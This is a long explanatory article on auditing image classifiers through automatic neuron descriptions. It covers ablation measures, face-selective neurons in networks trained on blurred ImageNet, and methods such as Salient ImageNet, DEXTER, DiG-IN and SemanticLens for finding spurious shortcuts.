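The score can miss a shortcut completely when two neurons respond to the same feature. Suppose neurons A and B each output 1 for a picture with grass and 0 otherwise, and a classifier labels a picture "cow" whenever A + B is at least 1. The test set contains 50 cows on grass and 50 horses in stables.

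| Neurons deleted | Accuracy | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| A | 100% | 0 |
| B | 100% | 0 |
| A and B | 50% | 50 points |

The classifier relies entirely on grass, yet both neurons have an importance of zero. Testing every pair would solve this example, but 1,024 neurons form 523,776 pairs, and the same redundancy could involve three neurons. Descriptions help by suggesting which neurons to delete together, such as every neuron described as "grass", "lawn" or "meadow". But if a program has described one of the grass neurons as "green objects", the auditor will miss it and the classifier may still rely on grass.

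Redundancy can also depend on how a network is trained. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with only five neurons in each of three layers. Zeroing one of these neurons reduced accuracy by 2.8% to 16.9% on average, depending on the layer. They then trained other networks with a form of dropout, a common technique, switching off one random neuron of a layer at every training step. These networks were about as accurate, but zeroing one neuron of that layer reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average. The neurons look unimportant when tested one at a time, even though all the network's information about a digit has to pass through those five.

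Gutknecht and colleagues also separate two reasons why a deletion can do harm. Let $X_i$ be the output of neuron $i$, $X_{-i}$ the outputs of all the other neurons in the layer, and $Y$ the correct label. If the error is measured as log loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability, deleting the neuron increases the error by

$$\Delta L_i = I(X_i; Y \mid X_{-i}) + (D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})$$

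The first term is the information about the label that only neuron $i$ provides, and it is zero for both grass neurons. $D$ measures how far the rest of the network is from making the best use of the information it receives. $D$ usually increases after a deletion because the later layers still have the weights that suited the complete network.

The Tile2Vec study suggests that the second part can be large. When Bai and colleagues pruned half of layer 2 and left the final classifier unchanged, accuracy fell from 71.63% to 49.5%. Accuracy returned to 71.54% when they retrained the final classifier, so the remaining neurons evidently still provided nearly all the information it needed. An auditor who wants to know how the current classifier works should leave the other weights unchanged. If the developer plans to delete the grass neurons and retrain the classifier, the auditor should test it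 again after retraining, because it may then detect grass through other neurons.

### Is zero the right replacement?

Setting a neuron to zero can disrupt a network for a reason unrelated to the feature the neuron detects. For example, a neuron might output between 4.9 and 5.1 for every image. Its output provides little information about the image, but later layers have adapted to a value near 5, so replacing it with zero may badly disrupt the network.

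A common alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the neuron's output with its average over many inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, explains the difference by splitting an activation into a mean and a deviation, $a_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The neuron with values near 5 could seem important under zeroing and almost useless under mean ablation.

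Zero is a normal output for many neurons in a ResNet, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In MILAN's experiment, though, the researchers deleted more and more neurons, and the network had not been trained with hundreds of them at zero for every picture. Some of the loss in accuracy probably comes from this difference from training.

Research on language models doesn't clearly favor either zeroing or mean ablation. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), zeroing often gives noisy results. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) instead found that mean ablation gave more variable results. The choice may matter less for the overall pattern than for individual neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.80 to 0.98, and the main findings held under both.

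*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both methods can produce unnatural activations, and instead replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different input. An auditor could adapt this to pictures by pasting the same cow onto grass and onto sand. She would run the sand picture through the classifier, but give the "grass" neuron its activations from the grass picture. If the score for "cow" rises, the neuron's response to grass influences the answer. This result is closer to what she wants to know than a fall in overall accuracy would be.

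### Cheaper measures of importance

Deleting 1,024 neurons one at a time requires running the test pictures through the network 1,024 times. Researchers therefore also use gradients, which show how much a class score would change if a neuron's output changed very slightly. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradients of all neurons for one picture. Deleting a neuron changes its output much more, so the effect can be very different from the one estimated from the gradient. Ablation-CAM switches off each channel and measures how much a class's score falls. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes this method as a substitute for the gradient, because it measures the effect of reducing a channel's output all the way to zero.

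Integrated gradients lie between the two. They average the gradient while all the activations rise together from zero to their actual values, then multiply the average by the neuron's activation:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

where $s$ is the class score and $a$ is the list of activations. Another option is the Shapley value, the average amount that a neuron adds to the score over all the orders in which one could switch the neurons on. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes Neuron Shapley, a method that estimates this value in order to take account of interactions between neurons.

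The table shows these measures for neurons A and B from the grass example, on a picture where both output 1. In the middle column, either neuron alone is enough to recognise a cow, so $s = \min(A + B, 1)$. In the last column, the classifier needs both, so $s = \max(A + B - 1, 0)$.

| Measure for neuron A | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in score after deleting A | 0 | 1 |
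| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in score after deleting A and B | 1 | 1 |

The gradient and the single deletion miss the neurons when either one is enough to produce the shortcut. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value detect them, but give the same result in both columns. The auditor therefore still has to try deletions to learn whether she must remove both neurons to stop the shortcut or only one.

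Relevance methods start from the class score and divide it among the neurons, working back one layer at a time. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, combine the resulting relevance scores with descriptions of the neurons. However, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the best-known relevance method, can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) gives examples and points out that integrated gradients don't have this problem. In the vision networks tested in *NeurFlow* (2025), integrated gradients also did better than LRP and plain gradients at scoring connections between neurons.

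The choice of test can change which measure looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared several measures on language models. Some gradient methods did well when the researchers replaced activations with those from another input, but much worse when the researchers replaced them with zeros. In the test with zeros, a version of LRP did much better than one of those gradient methods. So a measure that agrees closely with zero ablation may share the weaknesses of zero ablation.

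Simple measures can also mislead when researchers compare neurons from different layers. In the digit networks of Gutknecht and colleagues, a standard gradient measure had weak positive correlations of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.30 with the damage from deleting a neuron in each of the three layers. When the researchers combined the layers, the correlation became −0.30, because typical gradients differ between layers. MILAN's experiment combined layers similarly. In the digit networks, the information that only one neuron provides, which is the first term in the formula for log loss, predicted the damage better, with correlations of 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83. But these networks had five neurons per layer. In a larger network that reconstructs photographs of faces, with up to 2,048 activations per layer, the same measure was almost zero for the convolutional layers, so it couldn't have ranked their neurons.

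The size of a network's weights is even easier to measure. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest 10% of individual weights with the 10% whose deletion most reduced accuracy. The two groups overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The study tested single connections, so the exact figure may not apply to whole neurons. Still, small weights or gradients aren't enough reason for an auditor to dismiss a neuron described as "grass". Weights and gradients can help her decide what to test first, but she still needs to delete the neuron, alone and together with similar ones, and compare the effect with random deletions from the same layer.

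## Can descriptions find features that the training data was meant to exclude?

MILAN's creators used neuron descriptions to audit 12 classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They found 142 neurons that respond to clear human faces, compared with 213 in the corresponding classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet. So the descriptions led them to a feature that other researchers had tried to remove from the data. But this is weaker evidence about privacy than it may seem, because neurons that prefer faces also develop in networks trained without any pictures of human faces.

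### How researchers blurred ImageNet's faces

Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but many of the other pictures also contain people, such as someone walking a dog or drinking a beer. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) set out to protect the privacy of the people in the dataset, which is free for academic use. They ran Amazon's face detector on all 1,431,093 pictures and paid online workers to correct the boxes it drew. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17% of the collection.

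They then replaced each picture $I$ with a mixture of itself and a blurred copy:

$$I_{\text{new}} = M \cdot I_{\text{blurred}} + (1-M)\cdot I$$

The mask $M$ is close to 1 inside a face box and falls gradually to 0 outside it, which avoids a visible edge. A second version covers each face with a flat grey box, which removes all the information inside it, while blurring leaves some.

Blurring had little effect on overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 15 network designs on the ordinary pictures and again on the blurred ones, and tested each network on the kind of picture it was trained on. On average, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points for the network's first guess and by 0.4 points for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the five best guesses. Top-5 accuracy fell much more for objects that people hold or wear near the face, including harmonicas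 (8.93 points) and masks (8.71 points).

Some unblurred faces remained in the data. In the ten classes with the most faces, the corrected boxes still missed 19 faces in 500 validation pictures. ImageNet has about 1,280 training pictures per class, so at the same rate these ten classes would contain nearly 500 unblurred faces. They are among the hardest classes for the detector, and the rate for the whole collection is much lower. The researchers also left animal faces unblurred, except for a few that the detector marked and the workers failed to remove from its results. A network trained on the blurred pictures could therefore still learn from many dogs' eyes and noses.

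Yang and colleagues blurred faces to hide the people in their pictures, and didn't promise that a network trained on the pictures would ignore faces. They warn that even hiding people comes without a formal guarantee, because height and clothing can identify someone. They distinguish their work from research on what a trained model reveals about private data, since anyone can look at a public dataset directly. The MILAN paper instead examines whether classifiers trained on the blurred pictures still develop features that detect faces.

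### Searching the descriptions for five words

The audit in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* had four steps:

1. Take 12 classifiers that Yang and colleagues had trained on blurred pictures, and the same 12 designs trained on ordinary ImageNet.

2. Use MILAN to describe the same subset of convolutional neurons in both versions of each design. All exemplar sets came from unblurred pictures, since blurred ones could not reveal a response to clear faces.

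3. Find every description that contains "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth".

4. Inspect those neurons by hand and count the ones that are selective for human faces.

Ordinary classifiers averaged about 18 face neurons each (213 in total), while those trained on blurred pictures averaged about 12 (142 in total), a third fewer.

Blurring may not be the only cause of the difference, because the ordinary classifiers came from torchvision, a public library of trained networks, and their training may have differed in other ways. Yang and colleagues trained each design three times on ordinary pictures, with the same settings as for blurred ones, and those networks would make a cleaner comparison. Their results also show that networks can differ in ways that have little to do with human faces. After training on blurred pictures, accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9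 points for Siberian huskies, although most pictures in both classes contain no human face.

The audit shows that classifiers trained on blurred faces contain neurons that responded most strongly to clear faces among the probing pictures. Those pictures included no blurred faces, so the audit doesn't show that the neurons respond more strongly to clear faces than to blurred ones. A neuron could have learned from blurred faces to respond to an oval patch of skin under hair, and it would still pass the inspection. Yang and colleagues' pictures include a clear and a blurred version of each face, so the auditor could run both through the network and compare the neuron's activations.

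Even so, the 142 neurons in MILAN's audit suggest that some features useful for faces are already present before a network is retrained on portraits. Yang and colleagues had retrained their networks on 5,000 portraits to recognise attributes such as smiling and eyeglasses. Averaged over eight designs, the networks first trained on blurred ImageNet scored 53.6 out of 100, those first trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 53.1, and those with no earlier training scored 45.2. Yang and colleagues suggested that training on ImageNet may teach only simple features unrelated to faces, and that the networks learn about faces from the portraits. Retraining can produce more features useful for faces. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) reports that after networks trained on objects had learned to tell faces from objects, 10–20% of the units in their final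 layer responded more strongly to faces.

### What a keyword search misses

A description can match a keyword for the wrong reason, as with "dog noses", which MILAN gave to a neuron in an image generator. Inspecting the matches by hand removes such neurons. Nobody inspected the neurons whose descriptions lacked all five words, so the counts could be too low. A neuron that responds to faces could easily get a description such as "people", "hair" or "glasses". MILAN also tends to describe the surroundings, so a neuron that responds to faces in a crowd may get the description "athletes".

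The result also depends on how the search matches words. A search for "face" as a whole word misses "faces", while a search for the letters anywhere in the description also returns "surface". The second kind of search for "head" returns "headlights", which annotators used to describe one of the neurons in MILAN's training set. Searching for parts of words is safer when a person will check the matches, since the extra matches only make the list longer.

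Missed neurons matter more when the search misses a larger share of them in one group than in the other. Suppose the ordinary classifiers and the blurred-data classifiers each contained 300 face neurons, and MILAN used one of the five words for 71% of them in the ordinary classifiers and about 47% in the others. The search would return 213 and 142 neurons, and the apparent reduction would come entirely from MILAN's wording. These percentages are invented, but a difference in this direction is plausible. If training on blurred pictures makes neurons less selective, their exemplar sets will mix faces with other round or skin-coloured things, and MILAN will be less likely to write "face".

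The auditor can estimate how many neurons she has missed by inspecting a random sample of those that matched no keyword. If 10,000 neurons matched no keyword and 4 of 200 sampled neurons prefer faces, the search probably missed about 200 face neurons. An estimate based on four cases is rough, but she can use it to tell whether the search finds most face neurons or only a minority. Whoever inspects the sample should not know which network each neuron comes from.

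An auditor looking for neurons that respond to faces could also do without descriptions. She could run labelled pictures of faces and objects through the network and compare the activations, which gives every neuron a score that doesn't depend on MILAN's choice of words. Descriptions are more useful when nobody has collected labelled pictures of the feature, or when the auditor wants to notice things she hadn't thought of, such as differences between kinds of face.

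### Neurons for women's faces and Asian faces

In the MILAN paper, several of the 142 neurons seemed to respond selectively to particular groups. One appears to prefer female faces and another Asian faces, though neither responds exclusively to its group. The paper concludes that blurring doesn't prevent networks from learning highly specific features for these attributes.

Descriptions could plausibly find features that blurring was meant to remove, because blurred faces still contain identifying information. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), networks trained on faces blurred with YouTube's tool picked the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. A network that can learn to identify individuals from blurred faces can presumably also learn cues to sex or ethnicity from them.

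However, a set of 15 pictures is a small basis for a claim about a group. Suppose that a neuron responds equally to women's and men's faces, and that half of the faces it could respond to belong to women. The chance that at least 12 of its 15 strongest pictures show women is

$$\frac{455+105+15+1}{2^{15}} \approx 1.8\%$$

Among 142 such neurons, two or three would look like detectors of women's faces by chance, and about as many would look like detectors of men's faces. The calculation treats the pictures as independent draws, but real exemplar sets often contain several pictures of the same kind, which makes lopsided sets more common.

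A neuron can also appear to prefer a group because of which pictures are in the collection. If a neuron responds to long hair or lipstick, the pictures that activate it most will mostly show women, but that doesn't make it a detector of female faces. Both features remain partly visible in a blurred picture. To separate these explanations, the auditor would need pictures of men with long hair and women with short hair, and would have to compare average activations over many faces instead of looking only at the strongest.

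### Face neurons in networks trained without faces

If the 142 neurons arose because information about faces got through the blurring, they should disappear when researchers remove the pictures of faces altogether. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran almost exactly this experiment in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* to study whether face recognition requires experience of faces. They removed every ImageNet picture in which a program or either of two people found a human or other primate face, including faces in cartoons and artworks. The rule didn't cover dogs. They also dropped classes with too few pictures left, then trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 pictures, about half of the original training set.

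To find face neurons, they compared average activations on faces with those on 204 categories of objects. A channel counted as face-selective if faces activated it significantly more than the next-strongest category did. The last convolutional layer had two face-selective channels after training without faces and four after ordinary training. Five more networks trained without faces had one or two each. The face-selective channels that formed without faces in the training data were much less selective, with faces activating them on average 1.29 times as strongly as the best object category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network.

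Learning to recognise objects is enough to produce a few weakly selective face neurons. Xu and colleagues suspect that a network trained on objects learns such varied features that some combinations happen to suit faces. This could also explain many of MILAN's 142 neurons, in which case they don't show that the blurring was incomplete.

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) made the stronger claim that face-selective units appear without any training. They gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. That is only 0.6% of the layer's 43,264 units, where a unit is one position within a channel. Baek and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests, but false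 positives alone would produce only about 22 such units. If random weights were enough to produce face-selective units, the neurons in MILAN's audit might not depend on the training data, blurred or not.

Later researchers have mostly failed to confirm that these units respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. They chose units with one set of pictures, as Baek and colleagues had, then tested those units on a separate set that differed in colour, background or the kinds of object shown.

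- Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found that 14.6% of the units in one layer of an untrained AlexNet were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The untrained units were less selective, and their preferences didn't carry over to the second set of pictures.

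- Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, got the same negative result for an untrained ResNet-50. In eight trained versions, the preference for faces held up in the final stage but not in earlier ones.

- Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested 20 untrained networks of four designs. None met their strict criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. With a looser threshold some units qualified, but their preferences didn't hold consistently on new pictures.

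Baek and colleagues had also tested new pictures of faces, and their units still responded more to these than to objects. The disagreement may therefore depend on how much the objects and backgrounds vary, as well as the faces. A random filter might respond to an oval with dark patches, and whether that counts as a preference for faces depends on the other images in the test.

The table compares the counts. Those for Baek and colleagues are the numbers of face-selective units they analysed for each kind of training, apparently from ten networks per kind.

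| Study | What it counted | Ordinary ImageNet | Faces blurred or removed | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN's audit | Channels in 12 classifiers | 213 | 142 (blurred) | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Channels in one layer of AlexNet | 4 | 2 (removed) | – |
| Baek and colleagues | Single positions in one layer of AlexNet | 3,561 | 2,452 (removed) | 4,267 |

The counts are comparable only within a row. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) names incompatible measures of selectivity as one possible reason why studies of single units reach different conclusions. Within each row, training with fewer visible faces reduced the number of face units by 31% to 50%. MILAN's reduction of a third is in this range, even though blurring a face leaves far more of it than removing the whole picture does. Possibly, most of the face units that the ordinary classifiers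 lost were tuned to the details of faces, and most of those that remained came from learning about objects. The three methods differ too much to confirm this from the figures.

Learning from objects is a better explanation for the 142 neurons than random weights. Untrained units did poorly on new pictures, so random weights probably account for few of the 142. But the MILAN paper didn't test its neurons on a second set of pictures either, so some of them might fail the same test.

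### What a stronger audit would measure

The easiest baseline to add is an untrained ResNet18. MILAN takes 0.85 seconds per neuron, so it could describe the network's 1,024 neurons in about 15 minutes, and the auditor could run the same keyword search on the results. A more informative comparison would use the networks that Yang and colleagues trained with grey boxes over the faces. If those had about as many face neurons as the blurred-data networks, the information left by the blur would be very unlikely to explain them. Training several networks of each kind would show how much the count varies by chance.

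The probing pictures also need more variety. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that using different standard sets of test pictures identified very different units in the same network, so the auditor should report only neurons that respond more to faces than to other things in at least two sets. One set should include animal faces, because a neuron trained on dogs may respond to people only incidentally. For claims about sex or ethnicity, she needs equal numbers of faces from each group, with similar poses, lighting and backgrounds.

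None of this would show that a classifier uses its face neurons. Prince and colleagues show how to test this. They took an AlexNet that had learned to tell pictures apart without labels and added a simple classifier on top. They then set all its face-selective units to zero, measured the change in accuracy for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and did the same for units selective for scenes, bodies and words. Across classes, the accuracy losses from removing face units and scene units had a correlation of −0.21, and the average correlation over all pairs of groups was 0.02. Each group of units therefore mattered for different classes.

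For classifiers trained on blurred images, the auditor could look first at classes such as harmonica and mask, where faces and objects overlap. She could also run a classifier on a blurred photograph, replace the face neurons' activations with those from the clear version, and see whether the predicted label changes. This is the same swap as with the cow on grass and on sand. To test for unequal treatment, she could compare accuracy on the same objects held by people from different groups, with and without the neurons that seem to prefer one group.

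Counting face neurons can't show whether a classifier reveals who was in its training data. Xu and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of their face-deprived AlexNet, using 250 photographs of each of 133 people. It identified new photographs of them with 69.3% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the ordinary AlexNet and less than 1% for guessing. The face-deprived network had been trained on no human faces, so the usefulness of its features for identifying people can't be a sign that it had memorised anyone. An auditor concerned about leaks should use a membership inference test, which tries to determine from a model's outputs whether a particular person's data was in its training set.

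## Can descriptions reveal shortcuts nobody was looking for?

The face audit started with five keywords because the researchers already suspected that the classifiers would still respond to faces. An auditor without a specific suspicion has no keywords to start from, so she has to go through the neurons that contribute most to a class, find out what each one responds to, and decide whether it belongs there. Researchers have found surprises this way, such as palm trees counting as evidence for "ox". In the clearest cases, though, people made the discovery by looking at pictures, and automatic descriptions at most helped them choose which neurons to look at.

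As with the snow neuron in the ski-resort classifier, researchers cannot determine by measurement whether a feature belongs to a class. People can disagree about some cases, such as chairs on a patio or the colours that the EuroSAT classifier may have used to recognise land cover. To test whether a method can discover shortcuts, researchers therefore need a set of features that people have already judged.

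### People judge 1,160 neurons

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, created such a set. They call a feature core if it is always part of what defines the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it, like fingers in pictures of a band-aid. They applied these definitions to the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50:

1. They chose a robust network, one trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input pictures. Neurons in the last hidden layer of such networks often respond to things that people can recognise.

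2. For each class $i$, they ranked the layer's 2,048 neurons by average contribution to the class score and kept the top five. The contribution of neuron $j$ is $\bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$, its average activation on training pictures that the network assigns to the class, multiplied by its weight for that class.

3. They showed online workers the five pictures from the class that most activated the neuron, with heat maps of the active regions and versions altered to increase the activation. Five workers judged whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

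4. A neuron counted as spurious for the class if most of the workers chose a separate object or the background.

The study covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including those on which several networks did best and worst. The workers assessed five neurons per class and judged 160 of the 1,160 to be spurious. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious neuron, and "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt" had five.

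Singla and Feizi then tested whether ordinary classifiers depend on the same features. For each neuron, they took the 65 pictures of the class that activated it most and added random noise to the region where it was active. The new picture is $x + \sigma(z \odot m)$, where $x$ is the original picture, $m$ is the map of the active region, $z$ is noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. They used $\sigma = 0.25$, which leaves the content recognisable. For the class "drake", a standard ResNet-50 scored 95.4% on the clean pictures. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise covered any of the spurious features, such as the water, and by at most 4.6 points when it covered any of the core features, such as the bird's head.

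The noise test is useful because it links the workers' judgements to a second network's answers, but the reference set has gaps. The researchers warn that their approach may miss features without a location in the picture, such as gender. They also examined only five neurons per class, and found more spurious neurons at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the first three, which suggests that lower ranks contain more.

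In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) found that a robust ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 29.0% when it used only the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class. With those ten removed and all the others kept, accuracy was 34.7%. So a class with five core neurons in Salient ImageNet may still have a shortcut among the neurons not listed.

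### LINE and DEXTER describe the judged neurons

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that describes a neuron or a class without using any real pictures. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, completes a sentence such as "a picture of a ...". Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the program measures how strongly the picture activates the neuron. It then uses gradients, calculated back through the image generator, to adjust BERT's input so that the next picture activates the neuron more strongly. One class takes about ten minutes. LINE also looks for words whose pictures activate a neuron, but it needs only the activations, not the gradients.

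Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the two methods on six Salient ImageNet classes. The top neurons were core in three of the classes and spurious in the other three. The table lists each method's labels for all 30 neurons, in the same order.

| Class | Judgement | DEXTER | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | Core | tractor, truck, tractor, truck, ford | golfcart, European fire salamander, tractor, pickup, limousine |
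| Daisy | Core | flower, daisy, daisy, daisy, daisy | sulphur-crested cockatoo, ground beetle, spiny, daisy, tick spider |
| Rifle | Core | pistol, gun, rifle, gun, pistol | revolver, tripod, grand piano, gun accessory, revolver |
| Patio | Spurious | porch, chair, window, residence, room | sliding door, oxcart, iPod, golfcart, barber chair |
| Bathing cap | Spurious | child, shoulder, look, baby, population | head, swimsuit, macaque, shower cap, graduation attire |
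| Seat belt | Spurious | leg, face, field, railway, park | scooter mower, eye coverings, car mirror, car mirror, car mirror |

LINE's result on "seat belt" is the most useful for an auditor. LINE labelled three of the five neurons "car mirror", which suggests that the classifier recognises seat belts partly by the inside of a car. An auditor could test this with pictures of car interiors that show no belt. DEXTER labelled the same three neurons "field", "railway" and "park", which would be harder to test.

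Elsewhere, the labels don't separate core neurons from spurious ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues report strong agreement between the two methods on the core classes. But an auditor who treated odd labels as warnings would investigate core neurons labelled "salamander" in the class "jeep", "grand piano" in "rifle", and "cockatoo", "beetle" and "tick" in "daisy". Among the spurious neurons, "shower cap" looks like a reasonable feature for "bathing cap", as does "porch" for "patio".

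The odd labels may be accurate descriptions of the neurons. LINE looks for whatever activates a neuron most, while Salient ImageNet's workers saw only pictures from the class they were judging. A neuron that responds to thin parts around a centre could help the classifier recognise daisies and still respond more strongly to a tick. An auditor who wants to know what a neuron contributes to one class should therefore also check how it responds to pictures from that class.

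The comparison doesn't include a score for finding the bias, and six classes would be too few for a reliable one. The status of some classes is also unclear. Carnemolla and colleagues also describe five spurious features for bathing cap, patio and dog sled, but these are not among the three classes for which Singla and Feizi found all five neurons spurious. The later studies may have used a newer version of the labels.

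Carnemolla and colleagues also ran a larger test with 15 classes labelled with core features and 15 labelled with spurious ones. They generated 100 pictures per class from each kind of prompt and measured how well the pictures activated the class.

| Prompt | Classes with core features | Classes with spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4 | 43.1 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
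| DEXTER's prompt | 87.9 | 63.0 |

DEXTER hardly improved on the class name for the core classes, but it gained 20 points for the others, probably because it found parts of the usual scene that the generator doesn't draw from the name alone. In the dog sled example, none of the five features DEXTER described included a sled. The gain is suggestive but not conclusive, because scores within each group had standard deviations of more than 30 points.

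### Adding and removing sand

A description such as "sand" is more convincing if changing the sand in a photograph changes the classifier's answer. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) tried this with neurons labelled as spurious in Salient ImageNet. They found settings that make Stable Diffusion reproduce a real photograph, then adjusted them to raise or lower one neuron's activation. They penalized changes to the object so that mainly the background would change.

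Raising the activation of a neuron linked to "fiddler crab" made the background sandier, and lowering it removed the sand. Doing the same to a neuron linked to "prairie chicken" added or removed dry grass. The animals barely changed, but the classifier's confidence in each class rose and fell sharply with the neuron's activation.

Some of this effect is expected, since the neuron feeds directly into the class score and Singla and Feizi had selected it for its large contribution. But a higher activation doesn't guarantee higher confidence. The altered pictures from the Salient ImageNet method activated the neurons even more strongly, yet mostly reduced confidence in the class. These pictures consisted largely of artificial patterns, which probably affected other neurons too. The sand and grass examples are better evidence because the pictures still look like photographs.

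Augustin and colleagues then tested a feature without the object it usually accompanies. They altered photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to increase a weighted combination of neurons that earlier research had linked to "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and no part of a shark appeared, but the classifier labeled both images "great white shark" even though the boat and the alligator were still visible. This demonstrates a shortcut more strongly than the crab example because neither image contained a shark.

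DiG-IN produces pictures, so a person still has to describe what changed, which can be an advantage. In another network, DiG-IN found four neurons that each respond to a different kind of water, and none responded strongly to the pictures generated for the other three. Automatically labeling all four "water" would hide this difference, which matters if the classifier uses one kind of water surface to recognize sharks.

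### SemanticLens sorts neurons by what a task should need

SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, doesn't require anyone to read a description of every neuron. The auditor instead writes down what the classifier ought to use and what it ought to ignore, and the program compares each neuron with both lists. It works as follows:

1. Collect the 30 or so pictures that most activate a neuron, and crop each to the part responsible.

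2. Run the crops through the image half of a CLIP-type model and average the resulting vectors. The average, $\vartheta_k$, is the position of neuron $k$ in a space that pictures and text share.

3. Run each concept on the lists through the text half. Measure its cosine similarity $s$ to the neuron, and subtract the neuron's similarity to an empty text, $\vartheta_0$. The neuron's score for each list is that of its best match:

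$$a_k = \max_{c \in \text{list}} \bigl[ s(\vartheta_c, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k) \bigr]$$

4. Calculate how relevant each neuron is to the class, and inspect the relevant neurons that match the list of spurious concepts or neither list.

Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.26 to "palm tree", 0.16 to "curved horns" and 0.20 to the empty text (invented values). It scores 0.06 on the spurious list and −0.04 on the valid one, so the auditor suspects that it detects a spurious feature. If nobody had put "palm tree" on the spurious list, the neuron would probably score below zero on both lists, and the program would set it aside for inspection.

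An auditor can discover something new in this last group. The researchers applied the method to the class "ox" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Three relevant neurons matched none of the concepts on the researchers' lists. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they found that one neuron responded to Indian people, one to palm trees and one to watermarks. All three occur in ImageNet's pictures of oxen, which often show farmers ploughing. The researchers then added these concepts to the spurious list and repeated the comparison.

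The program narrowed the search, and people identified the features. Finding no matching label was more informative than choosing the nearest one on the lists would have been. But this method reveals an unexpected feature only when that feature resembles nothing on the lists. A neuron for coconut fibre could match "short, rough fur" and seem to detect a valid feature. A neuron that responds to several things may also match nothing. This happened often in VGG-16, and it leaves more neurons for people to inspect.

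Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether the spurious features affect the classifier's answer, using a method from SpuFix, a technique for correcting such features. They generated pictures that contained the features but were not meant to contain an ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox pictures. They measured the difference by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a real ox picture scores higher than a generated one.

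| Generated pictures | AUC |
|---|---|
| An Indian person, a palm tree or a cart alone | above 0.98 |
| All three together | 0.91 |

The classifier had "ox" among its top five answers for over half of the pictures with all three features. This shows that it uses the shortcut, but only partly, since it still gave most pictures of real oxen a higher "ox" score. The test would be stronger if people had checked that the generator hadn't added any oxen to the pictures.

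The researchers then compared the same network's neurons with lists of valid concepts for 26 more classes. Every class relied on at least one neuron that didn't match its list. These included a neuron that responds to snow for "shovel", one that responds to children for "screwdriver", and one that responds to people with dark skin for "steel drum". These findings are useful leads, especially the last one, but the overall result is less informative because every class failed, and a class can fail because its list omits a legitimate feature. A long-handled tool in snow may even be a fair reason to answer "shovel". Each finding needs its own test on the classifier's answers, as for the ox.

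### A list of known problems in skin-cancer pictures

The second SemanticLens audit had a better basis for its lists. Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues turned these criteria into visible concepts, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". They drew their list of spurious concepts from flaws that earlier studies had reported, including rulers, plasters, hairs and reddish skin. They examined a VGG-16 trained on a public collection of skin pictures. For the audit, they used a CLIP-type model trained on skin lesions, which is less likely than a general model to misread medical images.

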